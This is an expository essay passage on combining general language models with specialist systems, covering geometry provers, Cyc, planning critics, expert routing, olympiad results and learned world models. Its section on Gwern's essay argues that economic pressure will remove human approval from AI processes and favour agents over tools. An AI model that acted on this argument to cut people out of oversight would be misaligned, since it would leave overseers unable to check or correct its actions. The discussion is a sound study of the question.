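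*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the next version solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. The team improved nearly every part of the system, so the gain did not come from the language model alone. On 25 hard problems, for example, the new deduction engine took 3.4 seconds on average, compared with almost 20 minutes for the old one.

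Some of the improvements were to the connection between the language model and the engine. The original formal language could express only 66% of the problems, and the model's suggestions were no use for problems the engine couldn't represent. The new language covers 88%. The old engine also couldn't accept two names for the same point, which ruled out a useful trick. To prove that two lines cross on a circle, it can be easier to name the point where one line meets the circle, prove that this point lies on the other line, and conclude that it is the crossing point. The language model could suggest the extra point, but only the rebuilt engine could use it.

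This version also used a generalist for a small task, translating problems into the formal language. People had done this by hand, but Google's general-purpose model Gemini, given a few dozen examples, successfully translated 33 of 44 problems.

### Lenat and Marcus's plan for Cyc

Lenat and Marcus wanted to join a language model to Cyc, a much broader rule-based system. They argued that training makes a language model's output plausible but not necessarily correct. Cyc could show every step of its reasoning and the source of every fact, but it contained too little knowledge and handled ordinary language poorly.

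"Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI" describes five ways to combine Cyc with a language model. Cyc could reject the model's false statements. It could write training text about things too obvious for anyone to mention, such as the fact that people believe cats can breathe. The model could translate ordinary text into Cyc's formal language to help its knowledge base grow. Cyc could also work out further consequences of what a user had said and supply explanations with sources.

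Lenat and Marcus used examples as evidence. They asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether the listener had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular date. The result looked nearly right, but it made the date, not the listener, the one who touched the object. They thought even a garbled draft might save work if Cyc could repair it. Gemini's later success with geometry problems makes this part of the plan look more realistic than it did in 2023.

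Lenat and Marcus's best example of a working combination came from a medical project that paired Cyc with statistics instead of a language model. Records of patients' genes and diseases yielded many correlations, most of them probably meaningless. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and a series of reactions to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, which the researchers could look up. Lenat and Marcus say that starting from a correlation made the search for causal chains exponentially faster, but they do not report how many of the explanations were correct.

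Other groups could not easily test the plan. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees that language models are untrustworthy but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex. It proposes a different reasoning program for the same role.

### Planning with outside critics

Researchers have tested propose-and-check designs more thoroughly in planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. In Blocks World, a standard test, the goal is to arrange blocks into required stacks. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models could neither plan reliably nor check their own work. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. When GPT-4 criticised its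 own attempts at a graph-colouring puzzle, its results got worse because it failed to recognise correct solutions and moved on to wrong ones.

In the LLM-Modulo design, a language model proposes a plan and other programs, called critics, check it. "Hard" critics test whether each action is possible and whether the plan stays within limits such as a budget. Other critics, which can themselves be language models, judge style. A controller collects the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. Users can trust the finished plan only as far as they can trust the critics, and the system can't solve a problem unless the model eventually proposes a plan that passes.

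With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the system solved 82% of Blocks World problems and 70% of problems in a logistics domain. It solved only about 10% in a version of Blocks World with disguised names. The critics worked as well as before, but the model rarely produced a plausible plan for them to check.

A simpler design would have the model translate each problem for an existing planner. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a planner restricts what a problem can contain, whereas designers can add critics one at a time for whatever the task requires. They concede that a planner may be far more efficient where it does apply. The critics also need an accurate description of the domain. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model write a draft, which a human expert would still have to correct. The model would then do the job of MYCIN's knowledge engineer.

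*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on scheduling. With ten rounds, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8.3% to 23.9% on travel itineraries and from 3.4% to 40% on trips through several cities. These gains somewhat overstate how well the design would work in practice, because the critics came from the benchmark's own grading code. The system could submit ten answers and find out which one passed, which a person planning a real holiday could not do. However, critics written by GPT-4 Turbo worked about as well after small corrections. The system also gave no answer on the itineraries it could not solve, whereas a model on its own would have given a wrong one, and the success rates don't reflect this advantage.

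The claim that language models can't plan no longer seems to hold for the strongest models. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with a standard planner and found none that planned robustly. But Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave stronger models 360 new tasks, some of which needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without any tools, while the best classical planner solved 234. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini still solved 231. A separate program still checked every plan, though the model no longer needed its feedback. The classical planners typically took seconds on a single processor core, while the language models used vastly more computing power.

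Another option, which takes less computation, is to have the model write part of the planner. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), the same three researchers had language models write, for each domain, a Python function that estimates how far a situation is from the goal. An ordinary search program used the function to decide what to explore next, and solved more tasks than it did with a leading hand-designed function. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applied a similar method to problems with numerical quantities and often matched specialised planners. A bad estimate slows the search but cannot make it return an invalid plan. The model is not needed once planning begins, and people can read and correct the code it wrote, much as they could with MYCIN's rules.

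### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many recent language models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which the "experts" are small neural networks inside a larger one. Robert Jacobs and three colleagues published an early version in 1991. The layers in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) have up to thousands of experts, all with the same structure but different weights. A gating network, or router, picks a handful of them for each input.

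The input x is a list of numbers that represents a fragment of text. The router computes a score for each expert and converts the scores into shares, g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on, which are positive and add up to 1. It keeps only the few experts with the largest shares. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the output of the layer is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x),

where the sum covers the selected experts. If the router picks two experts with shares of 0.6 and 0.3, the result is 0.6 times the output of one plus 0.3 times the output of the other. The design saves computing power, because the model uses only a small part of its weights on each fragment.

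Unlike expert systems, these experts have no assigned subject or hand-written rules. Training adjusts the experts and the router together so that the whole model predicts text better. The router chooses experts for every fragment of text at every layer that has them, and no expert can answer a question by itself.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether training had produced experts in single fields, such as medicine or law. They found the 20 features of a text that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, then grouped these features by meaning. If an expert had a single field, its features would all fall into one group. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts have some coherence but are far from specializing in one subject. One explanation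 they offer is that developers train the router to use all the experts about equally, so when a batch of training text is mostly about one subject, the router has to spread that subject over many experts.

*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) also cites evidence that routing matches human subject areas only weakly. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) did find specialisation at a finer scale. For every subject it examined, some experts had more than the usual share of neurons specific to that subject, though these experts also served other subjects. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore one generalist with an efficient internal layout, and its success is not evidence for the first premise.

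### Choosing which part should answer

A hybrid that uses its specialist for only some questions needs a way to choose which ones. Suppose that a generalist answers 70% of questions correctly on any subject. A specialist answers 95% correctly inside its field and 20% outside it, and half of all questions fall inside. A router sends each question to the better part with probability r. The expected accuracy is

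- inside the field: 0.95r + 0.70(1 − r) = 0.70 + 0.25r
- outside the field: 0.70r + 0.20(1 − r) = 0.20 + 0.50r
- overall: 0.45 + 0.375r

With a perfect router, the hybrid answers 82.5% of questions correctly. With a router that chooses by coin toss, it answers about 64% correctly, which is worse than the generalist alone. The hybrid beats the generalist only if r, the share of questions routed correctly, is greater than two thirds.

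A narrower specialist needs a more accurate router. If only one question in ten falls inside the specialist's field and the router is right a fraction r of the time, overall accuracy is 0.25 + 0.475r, and the router has to be right about 95% of the time before adding the specialist improves accuracy. A generalist with many narrow tools has the same problem with each one, since most questions fall outside any one tool's field.

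The planning results of Corrêa and colleagues show how much good routing could help. In the Childsnack domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks and the best classical planner solved 23, while in Rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the planner solved 31. Sending each of the eight domains to the system that did better on it would have solved 279 of the 360 tasks, compared with 245 for Gemini alone and 200 for always picking the worse system. The 279 figure assumes that the results are already known when choosing a system for each domain.

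A verifier makes routing much less important, because the system can run both parts and keep whichever answer passes. If the generalist and specialist in the calculation err independently and the verifier is perfect, accuracy rises to about 87%, which is higher than with a perfect router, though the system has to do the work twice. This kind of check is possible for plans and geometry proofs but not for most medical advice.

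Without a verifier, the router needs information on both the subject of a question and how reliable each part is on questions of that kind. If the generalist does the routing, some of this information is about itself. Lenat and Marcus require a trustworthy system to have an accurate picture of what it knows and how good it is at various tasks. *How well language models know themselves* examines how much of this self-knowledge language models have.

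So far, people have often chosen which system handles which problem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes how Google DeepMind's researchers sent the plane geometry problem from the 2024 Olympiad to AlphaGeometry 2 and the other five to AlphaProof, a more general theorem prover. Cyc does more of its own routing, by estimating how long each module will take and interrupting those that run over. But it kept a slow general theorem prover as a last resort for decades, until Lenat's team noticed that more than a million calls in a row had run out of time and switched the prover off.

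## Whether general models absorb specialists or keep calling on them

A hybrid is worth maintaining only while its specialist can do something better or more cheaply than the generalist can alone. An attempt to merge the two can therefore end in different ways. In absorption, the generalist learns the specialist's skill and people retire the specialist. In cooperation, both remain and work on the same tasks. In separation, people keep both and use each for its own work.

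The conjecture's first premise describes cooperation between general models and specialist systems. If a general model absorbed the specialists, that premise would be unnecessary, because the later premises could apply to the general model alone. But this would also remove a safeguard, since retired specialists could no longer catch the general model's errors.

### Sutton's argument

The best-known argument for absorption draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). In it, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, claims that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in more knowledge. This helps at first, but as computing keeps getting cheaper, search and learning can use the extra power, while the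 built-in knowledge stops helping and complicates the program.

Sutton's cases come from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search and self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks.

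These cases and the fate of Cyc's first million entries support the claim about hand-built knowledge. They are much weaker evidence that general models absorb specialists, because the general methods produced specialist systems. The 1997 chess program, for example, ran on special hardware and could only play chess.

The argument from Sutton's lesson to the conclusion that general models will absorb specialists also assumes that a system trained on many tasks will outperform one trained by the same methods on a single task. This could be true if skills transfer, so that practice at proofs also improves programming, but false if different skills compete for the same weights. Sutton's essay does not discuss this assumption, so testing it requires comparing actual systems.

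### BloombergGPT and OpenAI's contest programs

An early case was BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights that Bloomberg trained in 2023 on text that was about half financial. It did better on financial tasks than open general models of similar size. GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, soon outscored it on most of the public financial tests given to both. OpenAI had almost certainly spent far more on training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of generality from the effect of money, though people often cite it as proof that specialising is futile.

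OpenAI later published a more informative comparison, which began with the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes three systems. The first, o1, was a general language model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Engineers made the second, o1-ioi, for the contest by training o1 further on programming problems and adding a hand-designed strategy. The third, o3, was a later general model with no such strategy.

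In the hand-built strategy, the engineers split each IOI problem into its subtasks, which earn points separately, and had o1-ioi write 10,000 programs for each one. The model also wrote code to generate test inputs. Ordinary software ran the programs on these inputs, grouped those whose outputs always agreed, and ranked the groups partly using a learned scoring function. The software then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtask.

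| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest site | IOI 2024 score (gold: about 360) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The strategy accounted for most of o1-ioi's gain over o1 on Codeforces, adding about 400 points to the 134 from extra training. At the IOI, it added nearly 60 points to the 156 that picking 50 programs at random would have scored on average. The same system would have scored 362 without the strategy if it had been allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, because it had often written a good enough program but failed to pick it out.

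The general model, o3, handled part of this selection problem by itself. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran it and its original solution on small inputs, and compared the results. Without being told to, it had learned something close to the method the engineers had built by hand. This is probably the best-documented case of absorption.

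The comparison is limited, though, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1 and ran it on the IOI problems only after the contest. OpenAI also did not report a version of o3 with further contest training and a hand-built strategy, so the results don't show whether specialising would still have helped. Earlier contest techniques had become unnecessary, but other developers evidently thought new ones would help. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model and a procedure built specifically for IOI 2026, with extra worked examples and reinforcement learning that rewarded code for passing tests.

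### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 two specialist systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and finished one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The two systems needed two to three days, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

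A year later, general models worked within the time limit and wrote their solutions in ordinary mathematical prose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that an experimental OpenAI model solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42, as did Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think. The Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its own. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported critics' complaints that OpenAI had disclosed little about the model's design, training data or costs. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell how heavily its "general-purpose" model was trained on olympiad problems.

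Publicly available models did much worse at first. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released competitions, found that they all scored below 40% on the same Olympiad. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, however, reported reaching gold-medal level with public models by adding repeated rounds of checking and revision. Part of the difference in performance therefore came from the procedure around the model.

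In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said that their systems had achieved full marks at a top maths contest under official grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. According to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), in The Straits Times, the investor Deedy Das also reported perfect scores for four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math. Those four scores are weaker evidence because AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). Axiom Math builds dedicated theorem provers, so if its score is right, a specialist system achieved full marks in the same month as the general ones.

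The contest shows that general models can now do what only formal provers could do in 2024, but generality may not be the reason, because the systems from different years also differ in almost everything else.

### One model in general and specialised versions

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) offer a much closer comparison in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They turned Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general language model from NVIDIA, into two specialists. They trained one on about 415,000 machine-written examples of proving, revising and grading, and the other by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems, with a different model grading its proofs.

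All three versions then attempted the same 30 difficult problems using the same procedure. Each version wrote 128 proofs per problem, graded each proof up to 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to eight rounds. A proof was accepted only if at least 60 gradings were usable and all the usable ones gave it full marks. A jury of three models from other companies then scored the results out of 210 points.

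| Version | Accepted proofs, round 1 | Accepted proofs, round 8 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Specialist trained on examples | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Specialist trained by reinforcement | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| All three together | 91 | 167 | 188 |

(The final score also counts the best available proof of each problem for which the system had accepted none.)

The general version started at half the first specialist's score and almost caught up by the eighth round, so more searching made up for much of the missing special training. The first specialist's early lead also came with more text generation. In a related run with the same number of attempts, it produced about 1.6 billion fragments of text in the first round, compared with about 0.3 billion for the general version. The specialist trained by reinforcement kept a clearer lead of 18 points. With only 30 problems,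 small differences between versions could be luck.

Combining the versions helped, though some of the gain came from the larger number of attempts. In a separate analysis of the first round, the two specialists together produced accepted proofs of 18 problems. Both solved six, the reinforcement-trained specialist alone solved seven, and the other alone solved five. Doubling the reinforcement-trained specialist's attempts recovered only one of the five it had missed. Although the two specialists were derived from the same model, they failed on different problems, which is the condition under which Minsky expected mixed methods to help.

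The specialists were also better at checking proofs. When a proof needed full marks all eight times a version graded it, the general version accepted about 32% of the proofs that the jury considered wrong, while the specialist trained on examples accepted under 5%. Requiring unanimous approval from both specialists cut this to about 1%, but it also rejected 81% of the correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues accepted this tradeoff because a rejected correct proof stays in the pool, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search.

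Some errors got past every version. One accepted proof claimed an optimum that an explicit counterexample refutes, yet the three versions gave it full marks in all 24 gradings. At the 2026 Olympiad, the combined system earned 30 points, one above the gold cut-off, but its own graders had estimated about 32. The discrepancy came from two problems on which the official graders gave it one point each. Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false statement. A general model that learns a prover's skill still lacks this guarantee, so people may keep using formal checkers long after general models can find the proofs.

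### Protein structure, weather and chess

Some specialists work on things that text describes poorly. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the position of every atom in a protein by comparing its amino acid sequence with related sequences from other species. GraphCast, a weather program from the same company, learned from about four decades of reconstructed weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, and repeats the step to forecast ten days. Each state contains more than 200 million numbers. In a 2023 comparison, GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the quantities tested, and it produced a forecast in under a minute on one machine.

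Both programs fit Sutton's lesson, at least in part, because learning from data outperformed hand-built models. But both are specialists, so they show that the lesson can hold even when general models don't absorb specialists.

Chess is hard for general models to absorb for a different reason, since text describes chess moves perfectly well. The engine Stockfish uses a small neural network to examine millions of positions a second, while a language model does billions of calculations to produce one fragment of text. A general model could in principle learn to play as well as Stockfish, but an agent with access to a computer can just run it.

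The best general models of 2026 are hard to compare with these specialists because developers seldom test both on the same task, though they do test general models on related ones. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's evaluations, covers protein design and ProteinGym, a benchmark on the effects of mutations. Neither task is the same as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, so even excellent scores would not make AlphaFold redundant. Yann LeCun's doubts about learning from text, discussed in *What a world model is and how one is learned*, would suggest that the gap in such fields will last.

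Cooperation can also end with the generalist becoming redundant. In advanced chess, people and engines play as teams. People chose most of the moves at first, but the essayist Gwern Branwen recounts in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they came to rely on the engine for most moves and added value by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, decided more and more games. The human partner had a far broader mind than the engine, but breadth was of little use in chess.

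### Papert and Drexler on many kinds of intelligence

Seymour Papert, who wrote *Perceptrons* with Minsky, expected such differences to last. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), he criticised the builders of both rule-based programs and neural networks for seeking one mechanism behind all intelligence, which he called a category error. Life may have begun in a single chemical process, but knowing that process would not explain a tiger's stripes. Likewise, a mechanism common to chess and falling in love might explain little about either. The point applies well to current systems. AlphaFold 2 and language models both use attention, a kind of network layer, but sharing it doesn't enable either to do the other's job.

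Papert also suspected, on technical grounds, that larger networks would scale badly. A small network had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn to tell whether two binary inputs differ. That task combines recognising "one, zero" with recognising "zero, one", each of which is much easier to learn alone. Minsky and Papert had proved that for certain simple networks, a combined task can be harder than its parts by an arbitrarily large factor. Language models have refuted the general form of this worry, since one network now handles thousands of tasks. His narrower question, which skills interfere with each other and how much that harms performance, is still a good one.

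Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, made the most developed case for many systems. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that advanced AI could consist of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document and diagnosing a patient from a set of records are both services. An agent that pursues an open-ended goal indefinitely does not fit the definition.

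A collection of narrow services can handle a new task by developing a service for it, because developing AI systems is itself a set of tasks that services can perform. The collection can gather data, train the new service, test it and put it to use. As Shah (2019) summarises the model, research and development becomes automated and each improvement helps produce the next, without any single general agent. On this view the general ability belongs to the whole process of producing services, much as an economy can do things that no worker in it can. Drexler allowed for agents, but as one product among many rather than "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

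The report appeared before large language models became the usual starting point for new systems. Developers now rarely train separate networks for translation and summarising, and use one general model for both. This weakens the picture of thousands of unrelated networks, but it weakens Drexler's main claim less, because one set of weights can still provide many bounded services. In Moshkov and colleagues' system, for example, versions of one model propose, grade and revise, each within limits that people set in advance, and nothing in the system pursues a goal beyond the contest.

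### Gwern's reply

Gwern wrote the essay to argue against Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool that gives people information and leaves the actions to them. The essay's arguments also apply to services.

The economic argument is about speed. If people take up a share h of the time a process needs, speeding up the rest can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. Where human approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. As programs improve, people account for more of the remaining delay, and competitors have a growing reason to remove them. Users also generally want an outcome, such as reaching their destination when they ask for driving directions.

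Gwern's other argument is that agency improves thinking itself. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which outside programs to use will usually reach better answers than one with a fixed routine. OpenAI's o3, for example, chose to write a second program to test the first. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. The proof assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also doesn't account for the harm an agent may do while learning.

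Drexler and Gwern disagree less than the titles of their works suggest. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a comment that sides with Gwern, quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". Gwern's argument doesn't imply that general models will absorb specialists, because an agent can be narrow, like a chess engine in a tournament, and a general model can be a tool, like a language model that only answers questions. If Gwern is right, someone will put an agent in charge of the services, and that agent may go on calling AlphaFold for years, which would be the kind of hybrid the conjecture needs. If Drexler is right, people can get most of the same benefits by connecting the services themselves, and it is less clear why any part of the system would need a model of the whole.

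### Evidence that would separate the views

Researchers could test whether general models absorb specialists by giving two teams the same data and computing budget. One team would train a specialist, and the other would add the same skill to a general model. They would then repeat the experiment with larger budgets. If general models absorb specialists, the performance gap should shrink toward zero as the budget grows. Papert's view implies that for some combinations of skills the gap would persist, or widen as the general model takes on more skills.

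A cheaper test is to take away an agent's specialist tools and measure how much worse it does, then repeat this with each new generation of models. The test should also record the computing power used per solved task, since Gemini used far more than the classical planners it beat. If a general model has learned a skill but needs a thousand times the computing power to perform it, the specialist is not obsolete.

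Deciding between Drexler and Gwern would require comparing the same models and tools in a fixed sequence of bounded services and under an agent that decides what to do next. Existing results only hint at an answer. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) ran five general models on the 2026 Olympiad problems, both in their developers' own agent software and in AutoFyn, a program for organising an agent's work. With AutoFyn, GLM 5.2's score rose from 20.7 to 32.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by 2.0, while Claude Fable 5 got full marks either way. This might mean that stronger models need less outside organisation, or only that the contest has become too easy to show a difference.

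Weather forecasting would be a better test of all these views. Researchers can compare every forecast with what happened, no system is close to a perfect score, and a general model would have to compete with specialists that are accurate and need little computing power.

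## What a world model is and how one is learned

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and test ideas on it before acting on them. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, traced current research on world models back to Craik in an April 2026 article. On this view, an animal without such a model could only react, for instance by flinching from pain or reaching for food. The conjecture's second premise is that a merged system would have such a model and that it would still work in new situations.

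### The definition

Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs builds such models, calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). The classic definition is fairly precise, though. A state s describes the situation at one moment, an action a is something the agent can do, and a reward is a number that scores the result. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, a model then has two parts:

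- p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s
- r(s, a), the reward to expect

To predict further ahead, a program feeds the predicted state back into the model with another action. Errors add up. If each prediction has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 100 predictions in a chain are right only about 37% of the time.

An agent seldom sees the whole state, since a camera doesn't show what is behind a door. Practical models therefore predict the next observation o′ from the history h of past observations and actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses this notation to compare such a model with two things that resemble it. A learned habit, which researchers call a policy, gives the probability π(a | h) of choosing each action, with no prediction of what the action will do. A video generator predicts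 the next image without being told the action, so in effect it averages over whatever people did in its training videos:

p(o′ | h) = Σ π(a | h) p(o′ | h, a),

where the sum covers all possible actions. Suppose that 90% of the drivers in the training videos turn left at a certain junction. The generator will give a probability of 90% to the view after a left turn, even if the car is about to turn right. Zhu uses "world model" broadly enough to include such generators, but they fall short of the classic definition because they have no input for an action. The weather program GraphCast falls short for the same reason.

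A knowledge base also differs from a world model. MYCIN could recommend a drug but could not predict the patient's condition a day after the dose. A knowledge base can contain a world model if its entries cover the effects of actions. *How a machine revises what it knows* discusses models that programs write as rules and code.

### A blocked path

A small example shows what a model adds to a habit. An agent on a grid three squares high and four wide starts at the left end of the middle row and has to reach the right end. Every move loses the agent one point, so the best route is three moves to the right.

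An agent that learns by trial and error can store a score for each move from each square. In the second square of the middle row, "right" has a score of −2, because the goal is two moves away, while "up" and "down" each have −4. Now someone blocks the third square. The agent moves right, hits the block and stays where it is. A common learning rule then shifts the score for "right" halfway toward −3, which is the penalty for the move (−1) plus the best score available from the square where the agent ended up (−2). The new score is −2.5, still the highest of the three, so the agent moves right again. Each collision lowers the score by another half point, and the agent hits the block four or five times before it tries another direction.

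An agent with a model stores where each move leads. After one collision, it changes a single entry to record that moving right from the second square leaves it there. It then searches the model and finds a four-move route: up, right, right, down. If the goal moves to another corner, the agent can keep all its entries for where moves lead and change only the rewards. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, regards this separation between how the world works and the agent's goal as the main advantage of a world model, because one model can then serve many tasks.

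The comparison slightly understates what habits can do. An agent trained in thousands of grids with blocked squares could learn to go around them without a model, so the advantage of a model appears mainly when the change is unlike anything in the agent's training. Searching a model also takes a lot of computation, since with four possible moves per square there are more than a million sequences of ten moves.

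### Practising inside the model

One way to avoid this cost is to use the model only for practice and act from habit afterwards. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, did this with a program called DreamerV3. Besides the world model, it has an actor, a network that chooses actions, and a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. The program works roughly as follows:

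1. While the agent plays, an encoder compresses each image into a short code.
2. Another network keeps a running memory of past codes and actions, which the model uses to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game will continue.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code and the memory. Training penalises poor copies, so the codes have to retain most of what was in the image.
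4. For practice, the program starts from a recorded moment and runs the model forward 16 steps, with the actor choosing the actions. The critic estimates the reward beyond the last step, and training makes the actor's more successful choices more likely.

DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and matched or beat methods that experts had tuned for particular benchmarks. Its best-known result is in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. Getting a diamond requires a chain of 12 items. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any human examples. That many steps takes about 58 days of continuous play, whereas an experienced person finds a diamond in around 20 minutes.

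The settings were general, but the program learned a new model for each task. As in most of Sutton's cases, a general method produced a collection of specialists. DreamerV3 also doesn't look ahead when it acts, so in the grid it couldn't use search when it met the block. If its past practice had not prepared it for a block, it would have to update its model and practise again.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings alone. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, with their mouse and keyboard actions, and did not let it play the real game until the test. It then found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long games, which no earlier program had done under these conditions, and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step towards a diamond, in 29%. A person also tested the world model itself by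 trying 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. However, the model bases its predictions on only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed into others.

One of the Dreamer 4 experiments tested whether a world model can hold in new situations. Minecraft has a main region and two others that look very different, one with lava and red blocks and the other with black towers. The researchers trained a model on video from all three but supplied the players' actions only for the main region. In the other two, the model achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement in accuracy that comes from having the actions for every region, so what it learned about the effects of actions largely carried over. When the researchers also left out the video of the lava region, the model's predictions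 there were poor.

### Predicting only what matters for a choice

Much of DreamerV3's training goes into rebuilding images, including details that don't affect any decision. MuZero, the DeepMind program that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe, doesn't rebuild anything. One network turns the current position into a hidden state, a list of numbers. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third estimates which actions look promising from a hidden state and how much reward will follow. Training compares these predictions with what happened over five steps in real games, and doesn't require the hidden states to resemble the board.

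MuZero chooses a move by searching a tree of possible futures. It extends the tree one step at a time, mostly along moves it has learned to favour, and then usually picks the move it explored most. In Go, chess and shogi, it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in, even though MuZero had to learn the effects of moves from play. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games.

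Search helped much less in the Atari games than in Go. Performance levelled off at around 100 simulated futures per move, and the agent already played well without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models may have been less accurate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the accuracy of MuZero's models by training 20 to 30 copies on each of three simpler tasks and comparing the rewards predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards. The predictions became less accurate as the way of playing differed more from MuZero's own. Searching along the moves MuZero already favours hides this weakness, because it keeps the search where the model is reliable.

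This is a problem for the second premise, because an agent needs its model most when its habits fail, and MuZero's model was worst in those cases in these tests. In the grid, an agent that had always taken the middle row would have little basis for predicting anything about the top one. MuZero's model is also harder to reuse, because a hidden state that keeps only what matters for winning one game may have lost what another goal requires.

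### Prediction in an abstract space

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, proposed a compromise called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Like MuZero, it predicts in a space of abstract codes, but it learns the codes from observation rather than from the rewards of one task. In a video of a ball rolling over grass, a model can predict the ball's path but not the position of each blade. A model that generates images has to guess at every blade, whereas a JEPA can leave the grass out of its codes.

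The encoder could give every image the same code. The next code would then be perfectly predictable but useless, because it would contain no information about the image. Designers have several ways to prevent this. LeWorldModel, a recent system that Zhu describes, pushes the codes to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

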